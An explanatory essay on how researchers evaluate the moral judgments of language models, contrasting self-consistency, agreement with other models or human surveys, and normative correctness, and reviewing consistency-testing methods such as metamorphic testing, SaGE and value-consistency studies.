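# Which evaluations of a language model's values need human or moral reference answers, and which do not

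## Four claims about a model's values and what each must be compared with

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them for moral advice, firms use them to moderate posts, and some models now act on a user's behalf, so researchers want to know what values their answers express. The usual test gives the model a short story that ends with a moral question, such as whether a nurse may break a promise to a dying patient, and records the model's verdict. Saying that a model "judges" the case is shorthand for saying that it produces text containing a verdict. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a survey of 45 datasets, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) stress that the process producing this text is fundamentally different from human thought.

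To score a model's verdict, a researcher has to compare it with a reference. The reference may be the same model's answer to another version of the question, a second model's answer, a survey of people, or a standard of right conduct that someone has defended by argument. It becomes a ground truth when the researcher treats it as the correct answer. What the researcher can claim depends on which comparison they make. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 moral evaluations, of which 52 compare the model with some reference standard and 28 assess its consistency (some do both).

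### The four claims

The most modest claim is that a model is consistent with itself, and the reference for it is the model's own answers. A researcher rewords a dilemma, swaps the order of the options or asks again, and counts how often the verdict stays the same, without needing to know which verdict is right. Clausen and colleagues call steadiness under paraphrase semantic consistency. They distinguish it from logical consistency, where the researcher gives the model an ethical policy (say, "never break a promise") and checks whether the verdict follows from it. The logical check needs more than the model's own answers, because someone has to work out what the policy implies, but it leaves open whether the policy is a good one. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) combines elements of both. It holds the model to a single ethical stance, varies the scenario slightly, and translates the free-form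 answers into logical notation to expose contradictions.

A separate claim is that a model agrees with another model, and testing it requires the other model's answers to the same questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) put 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models agreed on about 91% of final verdicts on average, while the human annotators agreed with one another on about 88%. The models may resemble each other because all three judge well or because they learned from much the same text, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

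A claim that a model judges as people do needs answers from people, and it has to specify which people. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on 19 moral topics in 55 countries. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the survey, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The average correlation across models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones, a gap that would be hidden if the models were called "human-like" without naming a population.

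Anyone claiming that a model resembles a group must also specify whether it shares the group's verdicts, its reasons or both. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the three leading models matched the human majority verdict on 88 to 89% of items, but their reasons differed from those humans gave. When an action was wrong, annotators and models picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, and the researchers measured the overlap between any two selections (0 for nothing in common, 1 for identical lists). Human and model selections overlapped by 0.35 on everyday moral cases. This is closer to human agreement than it first looks, since two humans overlapped by only 0.42, but the leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69. A claim that a model's verdicts are human-like therefore can't be extended to its reasons without further data.

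The most ambitious claim is that a model judges rightly. It needs a normative reference, meaning a standard of what is right or reasonable together with an argument for it. Because reasonable people often disagree on moral questions, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, the standard can be a defended range of acceptable verdicts instead of one correct answer for every case. "Judges rightly" is also ambiguous. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction that Haas and colleagues draw between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. A key of correct verdicts can at most support a claim about performance, because a model could imitate the surface of moral reasoning well enough to pass without having any stable commitments.

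### What people judge and what is right

Human-likeness and moral correctness belong to different branches of ethics. Descriptive ethics studies which actions people consider right or wrong, without judging whether they are correct. Normative ethics studies what makes an action right or wrong. A survey showing that most people in a country disapprove of divorce is a descriptive finding, and surveying more people would not answer the normative question of whether divorce is wrong. Clausen and colleagues recommend using representative samples, but acknowledge that even perfect representation would not yield correct moral answers.

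Agreement with people is easily confused with moral correctness, because a dataset of human verdicts looks like an answer key. In their survey, Clausen and colleagues give the example of ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues from which many later ones descend. It is presented as a test of principles from normative theories such as utilitarianism (judge acts by the well-being they produce) and deontology (judge them by duties). But paid online workers in North America and Britain wrote the items, and Clausen and colleagues find that some look more like questions of etiquette or personal preference. Researchers usually report a model's match with such labels as "accuracy", but Clausen and colleagues prefer "agreement", which doesn't imply that the labels are true.

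There is still a respectable reason to use people's verdicts. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, describe the reasoning that human judgment is the best proxy where no ground truth is available, and that people are generally competent moral reasoners, especially in clear cases. A paper that relies on this argument should state it. Machidon and colleagues more cautiously treat their human majority label as a pragmatic comparison point, "not as moral ground truth".

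### Three jobs for a model inside the test

Language models also help to build and run these tests. A common worry is that a model cannot fairly examine a model, but whether this applies depends on the task the model is given.

One use of a language model in an evaluation is to write the questions. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 short moral stories and kept a balanced set of 1,000. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of each story, with and without added irrelevant material. The researchers used a fixed embedding to compare the lists. An embedding is a program that turns texts into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's judgment of which features are relevant, though its stories may be dull or lopsided, and someone has to confirm that the added material is irrelevant.

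Another job is to compare two texts for agreement or contradiction. *MoReBench* (2025) uses a model to judge whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. To measure how often judges make mistakes, the paper scored several candidates against reference labels. The best, GPT-5, reached 77.46 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones, taken at its lowest across five categories of answer. *MoReBench* uses a cheaper judge that scored 76.29 and cost $1.91, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5. Errors at this rate can distort a ranking, but they don't change what the rubric counts as a good answer.

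The remaining job is to supply the answer key, and it is the only one in which the model takes the place of ground truth. Clausen and colleagues cite datasets in which language models supplied the moral labels for scenes from games and for film scripts. The labelling model's answers are then correct by definition. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), a paper on testing search engines, explains that no system can score better than the key, because any departure from it loses marks, even one that improves on it. Keys written by people have the same limit, but with a model-written key the limit is set by a model whose own moral judgment may be in doubt.

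A judge can tell whether two answers give the same verdict by reading them, but to decide which is the better moral answer, it must apply a standard of its own, which then serves as the reference. Kilov and colleagues liken this second use, where no outside labels exist, to having "the students mark each other's homework". Mohammadi and colleagues had the other 19 models rule each model's reasoning valid or invalid, but used only the surveys to score alignment with people.

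### An invented example

In this invented example, with invented numbers, a researcher writes 100 yes/no dilemmas, each in two wordings, and asks one model all 200 questions. The model gives the same verdict on both wordings in 80 of the 100 pairs. Its verdicts match an answer key written by a model 85% of the time and the majority of 50 human raters 70% of the time. An ethics panel has also reviewed the dilemmas, judged 60 of them settled, and published its reasons. On those 60, the model matches the panel 75% of the time.

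| Result | Strongest sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in 80 of 100 pairs | "Rewording left the verdict unchanged in 80 of these dilemmas." | "The model is right about 80% of the time." |
| 85% match with the model-written key | "The model agreed with the key-writing model on 170 of 200 verdicts." | "The model is 85% accurate on moral questions." |
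| 70% match with the majority of 50 raters | "On 140 of 200 verdicts the model sided with most of these raters." | "The model judges as people do." |
| 75% match with the panel on settled cases | "Where the panel considers the matter settled, 90 of 120 verdicts met its standard." | "The model judges rightly three times in four." |

We can't tell which verdicts are good from the 80 pairs in which the verdict stayed the same, because a program that answered "no" to everything would keep its verdict in all 100. The 20 pairs in which it changed contain at least 20 mistakes, provided that both wordings in each pair have the same right answer.

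The 85% is the highest of the four figures and the easiest to overstate. If the two models make the same mistake, it counts as a success. The researcher could make the figure more informative by having people check the answer key, but the figure would then depend on those people's judgments.

Assume that the majority of the human raters gave the same verdict for both wordings of each dilemma. In each of the 20 broken pairs, the model said yes once and no once, so exactly one verdict matched the majority. Those pairs account for 20 of the 140 matches, and the other 120 must come from 60 steady pairs. On the remaining 20 dilemmas, the model opposed the majority both times, and the consistency test does not distinguish those 20 from the 60. A majority can also be anything from 26 to 24 up to 50 to 0, and disagreeing with a 26-to-24 majority is little evidence of how human-like the model is.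 The 50 raters also don't represent people in general unless the researcher sampled them to do so.

The panel's figure is the only one that bears directly on moral correctness, and it covers 60 dilemmas. The model has no score on the other 40, which may well be the hard ones. Any weakness in the panel's reasons also weakens the figure. For a reader who rejects those reasons, 75% is only the rate at which the model agrees with the panel. An average of the four results, 77.5%, would not measure anything.

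Real results can differ in a similar way. In the survey comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, other models validated about 76% of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-mini, a moderate-to-high share, but its ratings matched the World Values Survey least well of all 20 models. Across all 20, self-consistency and survey match rose together (a correlation of 0.76), so one may help predict the other, but a prediction of human-likeness still had to be checked against the human survey.

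### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish between the reliability and validity of a questionnaire score. Reliability is how stable the score is when someone repeats the measurement, perhaps with slightly altered questions. Validity is how well the evidence supports the interpretation of the score. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook relation that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. Answers that change with the order of the options are poor evidence that a model has a settled moral view, but stable answers don't by themselves show what the questionnaire measures.

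The same result can be valid support for one claim but not for another. In the invented example, the 80 pairs are good evidence that the verdicts survive rewording, but they are no evidence that the verdicts are correct. The claim that a model is steady also needs human data if it means steady by human standards. People's answers shift under rewording too, so Jung and colleagues asked 150 people in the United States to answer both the original and the reworded items of three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality. Most of the 17 models they tested fell within the human range. Reversing the order of the answer options made the models' answers far less consistent than rewording did. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the order was reversed.

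They then compared the questionnaire scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks. They tested for sexism by having the models write reference letters for men and women, and for racism by having them recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The correlations were negative, meaning that models that showed more bias in the task tended to appear less biased on the questionnaire. Ranking the models by their questionnaire scores would therefore have put them in roughly the reverse order of their bias in the tasks.

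Reliability can improve while a measure of correctness gets worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself preferred in paired comparisons. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options flipped the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% afterwards. Over the same training, its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, a decline that the reordering test alone would have missed. The drop is small, though larger than chance would readily explain, and finding the moral of a fable is a narrower skill than judging a moral dilemma.

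## The case for testing consistency instead of correctness

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could detect that decline because the fables came with a key of correct morals. Most moral dilemmas have no such key, so some researchers want evaluators to test how a model's answers fit together instead. They argue that a researcher can demonstrate inconsistency without first settling a moral dispute, while scores for correctness depend on keys that nobody is well placed to write. They don't claim that consistency is all there is to good judgment. The idea of testing for consistency comes from software testing, where engineers had the same problem decades earlier.

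### The oracle problem

To test a program, an engineer runs it on some input and decides whether the output is right. Engineers call a procedure for deciding this a test oracle. If the program puts names in alphabetical order, the oracle is trivial, since anyone can check the order. If it simulates a climate or ranks web pages, there may be no practical way to tell whether the output is right, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define ground truth as a purely conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

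When engineers have no correct answer to check a program's output against, they use substitutes. A person can read each output, which is slow and expensive. Or someone can independently write a second program for the same job, so that any difference between the two outputs reveals a fault in at least one of the programs. Comparing two language models' verdicts works the same way, except that the models are far from independent.

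Language models make the problem worse even outside ethics. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, that many questions have several acceptable answers, and that requirements such as "helpful" or "unbiased" are too loose to turn into an exact check. Human judgment, the substitute for such a check, has also become less dependable. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses from online survey platforms may be compromised, a growing problem now that language models can fill in surveys. That range is too wide to tell us much about any particular dataset, but researchers who pay for human verdicts can no longer be sure of getting them.

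### Relations between outputs

In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a way around the oracle problem. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, rather than what the output should be for a given input.

Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the exponential function, eˣ. Few people know the value of e^0.3, but e^0.3 multiplied by e^−0.3 must equal 1. If the program's two outputs multiply to 1.2, it has a fault.

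The rule that the two outputs multiply to 1 is a metamorphic relation, which Zheng and colleagues define as a necessary property of the function the program should compute, linking two or more inputs and their outputs. A program that violates the rule is therefore incorrect, but some incorrect programs satisfy it, such as one that returns 1 for every input.

To use a metamorphic relation, the tester takes a source input, alters it to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether the relation holds. In an invented moral example, a nurse called Maria has promised a dying patient not to tell his brother about the illness, and she wonders whether she may tell the brother anyway. The follow-up is the same story with a nurse called Anna, and the relation is that both nurses get the same verdict. If the model's verdict is that Maria may tell the brother but Anna may not, the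 model has violated the relation. The tester can detect this without deciding whether a nurse may break such a promise. Some relations require the answer to change. In a story where Tom cheats Ben, swapping the names should move the blame from Tom to Ben.

Much of the appeal is economic, because a tester can write one relation and apply it to any number of cases without labelling them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. The average failure rate was 18%, but only about 62% of the 937 failures they checked by hand were real faults. They also acknowledge that comparing outputs with known right answers detects more faults. The case for metamorphic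 testing is therefore strongest where right answers are expensive or unavailable, and its defenders think this is true of ethics.

### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize the method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They had another reason to avoid answer keys, because if a model became better than people at some task, people's answers would be a poor standard for it.

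Write *f* for the model, *x*₁, *x*₂, … for the questions, and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the true answers, which nobody knows. A consistency rule has two parts. *P* is a condition on the questions, and a person can check it by reading them. *Q* is a condition on the answers. According to the rule, whenever *P* holds of the questions, *Q* holds of the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

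*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

One of their examples is about forecasting football. A team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so the probability of surviving must be at least as high as the probability of winning. If a model puts Argentina's chance of winning at 50% and its chance of surviving the group stage at 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

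To prove this, suppose all the model's answers were true. They would then be *y*₁, *y*₂, …, and *Q* would hold of them, because *P* holds of the questions. So if *Q* fails, at least one answer is false, though the proof doesn't show which one.

The same scheme fits moral questions, as these invented examples show:

| The pair of questions (*P*) | What must hold of the true answers (*Q*) | Answers that break the rule |
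|---|---|---|
| The same story with the nurse's name changed | The verdicts are the same | Maria may tell the brother, Anna may not |
| "Is it permissible to tell him?" and "Is it wrong to tell him?" | One answer is yes and the other is no | Yes to both |
| Two thefts that differ only in that the second victim loses more | The second theft is at least as bad | 7 out of 10 for the first theft's wrongness, 4 for the second's |

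Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that they take to hold without exception, so that every violation is a real mistake. They call this soundness, and in return they accept that they will miss many mistakes. (Barr and colleagues use the word the other way round. For them a sound oracle passes only correct behaviour, and a metamorphic check is not sound in that sense.)

Fluri and colleagues' experiment on bail is the closest of their experiments to ethics. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using criminal records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. For each suspect, they made ten altered versions with a better or worse record and the same demographic details. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Hardly anyone thinks that an extra felony strengthens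 the claim to bail, though lawyers may disagree about whether a particular suspect should get it. The rule is far less controversial than the verdicts it tests, which is probably the best argument for using the method on moral questions. Fluri and colleagues add that the model's consistent decisions weren't necessarily legally correct.

The method also works on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating the board makes no difference to the game in some positions without pawns, but in one such position it drastically changed the program's estimate of who was winning. Even a novice can see that at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong. Such large discrepancies were rare.

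This argument assumes that a true answer exists. Fluri and colleagues state this explicitly, describing the ground truth as "unknown (but it exists)". The assumption is reasonable for chess positions and football results, but people dispute whether every ethical dilemma has one correct verdict. If yes and no are both acceptable answers about the nurse's promise, a model that says yes for Maria and no for Anna has not necessarily made a mistake in either case, and the proof no longer holds.

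### Treating like cases alike

Most people would still object if someone forbade Anna to do something but permitted Maria to do it. Moral philosophers know this objection as the demand to treat like cases alike. R. M. Hare gave it an influential modern form in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), where he called the principle universalizability. Anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong any other act that is like it in the relevant respects, and a mere change of person is not a relevant difference. Hare thought this follows from the meaning of moral words. Someone who calls one thing red but denies that another thing exactly like it is red hasn't grasped the word "red", and "wrong" works the same way.

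Hare thought that moral judgments prescribe conduct and are not primarily reports of fact, but that they are still universalizable. His version of the demand therefore doesn't depend on the true answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ that the proof above requires. A hospital that acted on both of the model's verdicts would have treated two nurses differently for no reason, and the nurse it disciplined would have a fair complaint, even if a computer program can't be committed to anything by the words it produces.

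The demand for consistency doesn't determine which verdict to give. Hare's own hard case is a Nazi so fanatical that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. This man is consistent, and Hare conceded that an appeal to universalizability won't persuade him.

In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people demand consistency in ordinary argument, which they call moral consistency reasoning. One person points out that another has judged two cases differently, and the other has to find a morally relevant difference or change one of the judgments. Peter Singer's argument about famine has this form. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must give about what the clothes are worth to save a child abroad. A listener can respond by giving more, by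 arguing that distance matters, or in principle by deciding that the drowning child has no claim either. Almost nobody does the last, because the conviction about the pond is too strong to give up. Consistency reasoning can therefore improve people's views, but it relies on convictions they already hold. A consistency test can show a researcher that two verdicts conflict, but something else has to settle which one should change.

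### Reasonable disagreement and majority votes

The lack of moral ground truth is a problem for the proof, but it is Snoswell and colleagues' reason for testing consistency. They regard ground truth as unattainable in moral evaluation, except in extreme cases. They borrow the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people may reasonably disagree, and they think it applies to most moral problems above a certain level of complexity.

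People who build datasets often deal with disagreement by asking several raters and recording the majority verdict. Other critics had already objected that paid online workers don't represent everyone affected by a model's verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues object that even with a perfectly representative sample, different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, there is no agreed way to choose a method, and the combined judgments may contradict each other.

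For example, suppose three raters are judging whether Maria was wrong to tell the brother. They all accept that she acted wrongly if and only if her promise was binding and she had no excuse for breaking it.

| | Was the promise binding? | Did she lack an excuse? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

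Each rater's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most raters say that the promise was binding, most say that Maria had no excuse, and most say that she did nothing wrong. A researcher who takes a vote on the last question will enter "not wrong" in the answer key. A researcher who takes votes on only the first two questions and infers the last answer from them will enter "wrong". No verdict can match both keys, and the votes don't settle which key is better. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work Snoswell and colleagues cite, proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgments can meet a few plausible conditions and still give consistent answers for every possible group of raters.

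Snoswell and colleagues go further and say that incoherent results are highly likely. How likely they are depends on the raters. If two of the three had given identical answers to every question, the majority's answers would have been as consistent as theirs, and people often agree on clear cases. The argument is therefore strong for hard dilemmas and weak for cases such as gratuitous cruelty, which fits the exception Snoswell and colleagues make for extreme cases.

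Current practice, according to their survey, is far from what they recommend. Only 10 of the 69 papers test whether verdicts are reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds whether or not they match a particular answer, while 52 use a reference standard and 28 test consistency. The searches ended in July 2025, and the number of such papers had been doubling about every 14 months, so the proportions may have changed since.

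### Four marks of a reasonable agent

In place of ground truth, Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard that people with different moral outlooks already apply to each other, which is to be reasonable. They give a reasonable agent four marks:

- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range;
- it can justify them with adequate reasons;
- it is consistent across morally similar situations;
- its mistakes are reasonable ones.

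The argument for this standard is practical. People who disagree about ethics can still cooperate if they can predict how others will respond to moral reasons, trust them to stick to reasons they have endorsed, and guard against their likely mistakes. An adviser that permits Maria to speak and forbids Anna is hard to rely on, even if each verdict is defensible on its own. The argument doesn't depend on any claim about moral truth, and a model can meet the standard while disagreeing with most people about a hard case.

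However, consistency is the only one of the four marks that a researcher can test mainly with the model's own answers. Someone has to set and defend the boundaries of the acceptable range, and decide what makes a reason adequate. For judging reasons, Snoswell and colleagues recommend splitting moral justification into steps and comparing the model with expert humans at each step. Someone must also establish that an answer is a mistake before calling it a reasonable one. Hare's fanatic would pass the consistency test despite giving unacceptable verdicts. The proposal does not require a single correct answer for each case, but it still relies on a fairly demanding normative reference.

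Evaluators have done little of this work. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers on the reasonableness of verdicts, but they describe the question of an acceptable range as "still untouched", so those ten apparently don't address it. They also consider a justification valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as equally binding in similar cases. If a model excuses Maria because the brother needs to know for the sake of his health, it should excuse Anna for that reason too. None of the 69 papers investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its verdicts.

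Lazar's group, MINT Research Lab, has since organised its research around properties of good reasoning that don't depend on the model's verdict. It asks whether a model notices what matters, connects reasons to features of the case, gets from those reasons to a verdict, and makes judgments that fit together. The group admits that people dispute these properties too, "but plausibly less so" than verdicts, and that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. Likewise, one broken pair of *P* and *Q* proves a mistake, but no number of intact pairs can rule mistakes out. Even Kilov and colleagues, who tested models with irrelevant material in the MORPH-1K benchmark, relied on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models pick out the right features in stories without that material.

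## How value-consistency tests work and what they have found

MORPH-1K is one of several tests that score a model's answers about values mainly by comparing them with one another. These tests have produced conflicting results. In 2024, one team called the leading models morally inconsistent, while another found large models about as consistent as people. In July 2026, Kilov and colleagues reported that models pick out much the same moral features whether or not a story contains distractions. A month later, *Incoherent by Design?* reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. Much of the conflict arises because the teams varied their questions in different ways and scored the answers differently.

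### Rules of thumb and semantic graphs

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, set out to measure whether a model follows the same moral rule when a user rewords a question. SaGE is short for Semantic Graph Entropy. The test has five steps:

1. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, paraphrases each of 10,000 moral questions five times, and a scoring program filters out poor paraphrases.
2. Eleven models answer the paraphrases.
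3. Vicuna condenses each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a sentence about what is right or wrong.
4. An embedding program turns the rules into numbers, which gives a distance in meaning between any two rules for the same question.
5. A formula combines the distances into one score per question.

The rules of thumb are summaries written by a second model, Vicuna, rather than rules found inside the model under test. One example that Vicuna received as a guide pairs the question "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" and the answer "It is never worth it" with the rule "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", although the answer doesn't mention cowardice. If two rules differ, the difference may come from Vicuna, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that this step can add its own inconsistencies.

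For the formula, write *n* for the number of rules and *d*ᵢⱼ for the distance between rules *i* and *j*, where 0 means that they have the same meaning. Each rule has a share of the total distance, and λ is the average distance:

*p*ᵢ = Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

λ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ / (*n*(*n* − 1))

SaGE = 1 − λ · (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

The sum in the last line is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Dividing by log *n* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This formula is a reconstruction, because the one in the paper uses similarities instead of distances and lacks the minus sign, so a set of identical rules would score at least 2. With distances, which the paper uses when it describes the graph, scores fall between 0 and 1 and rise with consistency, as the published scores should.

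Maria is the nurse who promised a patient not to tell his brother about the illness. Suppose a model answers three paraphrases of the question of whether she may tell the brother, and its answers yield the rules "You should keep a promise to a patient", "It is wrong to break a promise to a patient" and "You should tell a family about a serious illness". If the distance is 0.1 between the two rules about promises and 0.7 between each of them and the rule about families, the rules' total distances are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, and their shares of the sum are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47. The average distance is 0.5 and the scaled entropy is 0.97, so the SaGE score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.52.

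If the last rule had also been about keeping promises, at a distance of 0.1 from the others, the score would have been 0.90. The entropy makes little difference in this example, since one minus the average distance is already 0.50. A score of 0.52 therefore means roughly that the rules are, on average, moderately far apart in meaning, not that 52% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Scores ran from 0.24 for OPT-125M, a very small model, to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 at 0.64. Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. The paper defines moral consistency as following equivalent rules, but these scores come from applying the formula to the models' answers. When the researchers applied it to the rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.48 and Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 0.58. No threshold separates consistent from inconsistent models,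 and nobody measured how people would score, so "inconsistent" means little more than scoring well below 1.

Human annotators helped check the metric by marking whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. SaGE's correlation with their judgments was 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules, slightly higher than the 0.52 and 0.53 of BERTScore, an older measure of similarity in meaning. The human judgments served as a reference for whether two answers had the same meaning, which is much easier to judge than whether either is right.

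Bonagiri and colleagues also tried two ways of making the models more consistent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made repeated answers to an identical question more consistent but made almost no difference across paraphrases. Giving GPT-3.5 a human-written rule to keep in mind worked better, raising its score from 0.44 to 0.55. A bad rule might have worked just as well, since the score doesn't depend on what the rule recommends.

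To compare consistency with correctness, Bonagiri and colleagues used two non-moral tests with answer keys. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and HellaSwag asks for the sensible continuation of a short passage. They found no significant correlation between accuracy and the consistency score, SaGE, across nine models and concluded that the two are independent. Within the OPT family, the largest model was much more accurate on HellaSwag than the smallest (71% versus 31%) but no more consistent (a SaGE score of 0.15 versus 0.16).

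"Independent" is still too strong a word. Across all nine models, the published figures give a correlation between consistency and test scores of 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.62 for HellaSwag. With only nine models, even the 0.62 correlation could have arisen by chance, but the sample is also too small to show that there is no relation. Neither test is about ethics, so these correlations don't show how consistency relates to good moral judgment.

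### Four kinds of consistency and a human yardstick

A more favourable picture came from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They looked for four kinds of consistency in a model's answers:

- across paraphrases of one question;
- across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal;
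- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question;
- across translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrases and translations. Together they come to about 8,000 questions on 335 topics, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because they changed the meaning. They removed one of the three because asking whether the government *should* provide undocumented immigrants with a path to citizenship differs from asking whether it has a *responsibility* to do so.

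For a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each option, such as 55% to supporting euthanasia and 45% to opposing it. Moore and colleagues score how much these probabilities move from one version of the question to the next. They start from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities *P* and *P*′:

*D*(*P*, *P*′) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*′ ‖ *M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *P*′)

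KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum, over the options, of *P* log(*P*/*M*), and it grows as *P* moves away from *M*. To compare more than two versions, the researchers find the set of probabilities closest to all of them, called the centroid, and average the versions' distances from it. A score of 0 means the probabilities are the same in every version.

A model that goes from certain support to certain opposition scores about 0.46, the maximum with two options. This score is the square root of the divergence, which is 0.22 in natural logarithms. On the same scale, a model whose support falls from 55% to 45% scores about 0.04. A count of changed verdicts would include both models.

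Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people, 84 on related questions and 81 on paraphrases. The average inconsistency across related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 70B. Like the participants, this model was consistent on women's rights (an inconsistency score of 0) and inconsistent on euthanasia (about 0.4). Across paraphrases, large models were about as consistent as people or more so. On uncontroversial topics such as national parks, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 17%.

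Several choices help explain why the models did well. The favourable conclusion applies to models with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas Moore and colleagues note that earlier reports of inconsistency came largely from smaller models. A score of 0.19 out of a possible 0.46 might have looked poor without human results for comparison. The scoring may also have favoured the models. People chose one answer, so every change counted in full, whereas a model could change its preferred answer and receive only a small penalty. The human comparison is also limited to controversial American topics in English, and no people took the translation or open-ended tests.

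A model that always gave each option 50% would score a perfect 0 for inconsistency, so a low score doesn't require a definite view. This may be related to another of the paper's findings, that base models, which haven't yet been trained into chat assistants, are usually more consistent than the finished assistants. Llama 3's base version had an average inconsistency of 0.12 across related questions and scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, so it was about equally consistent on all of them.

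A change in answer across related questions is also not always a mistake. Someone may approve of euthanasia morally and still oppose legalising it. Moore and colleagues therefore expected less consistency across different questions on a topic than across paraphrases of the same question. They call consistency necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour, since a model "would have to have the right values to be consistent over".

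### Rewording in newer models

Both 2024 studies are out of date as descriptions of the models people use now. More recent results on rewording are mostly closer to those of Moore and colleagues. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a mode that makes the model reason before answering. In both modes, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

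*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger check, which compared four models' answers to 262 questions with their answers to paraphrases of those questions. One question is whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. The paper found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put a subject such as the dog first. These are overall rates, so changes in opposite directions on different questions could have cancelled out. The paper also cautions that other rewordings might have an effect.

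*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it includes repeated runs of the same question. It covers 129,156 judgments by four models from 2024 and 2025. Superficial changes to a dilemma flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but the models also changed their verdicts 4 to 13% of the time when the question was identical, so most of the flips may be due to chance. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well above that range. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that rewording alone seldom changes a recent large model's verdict.

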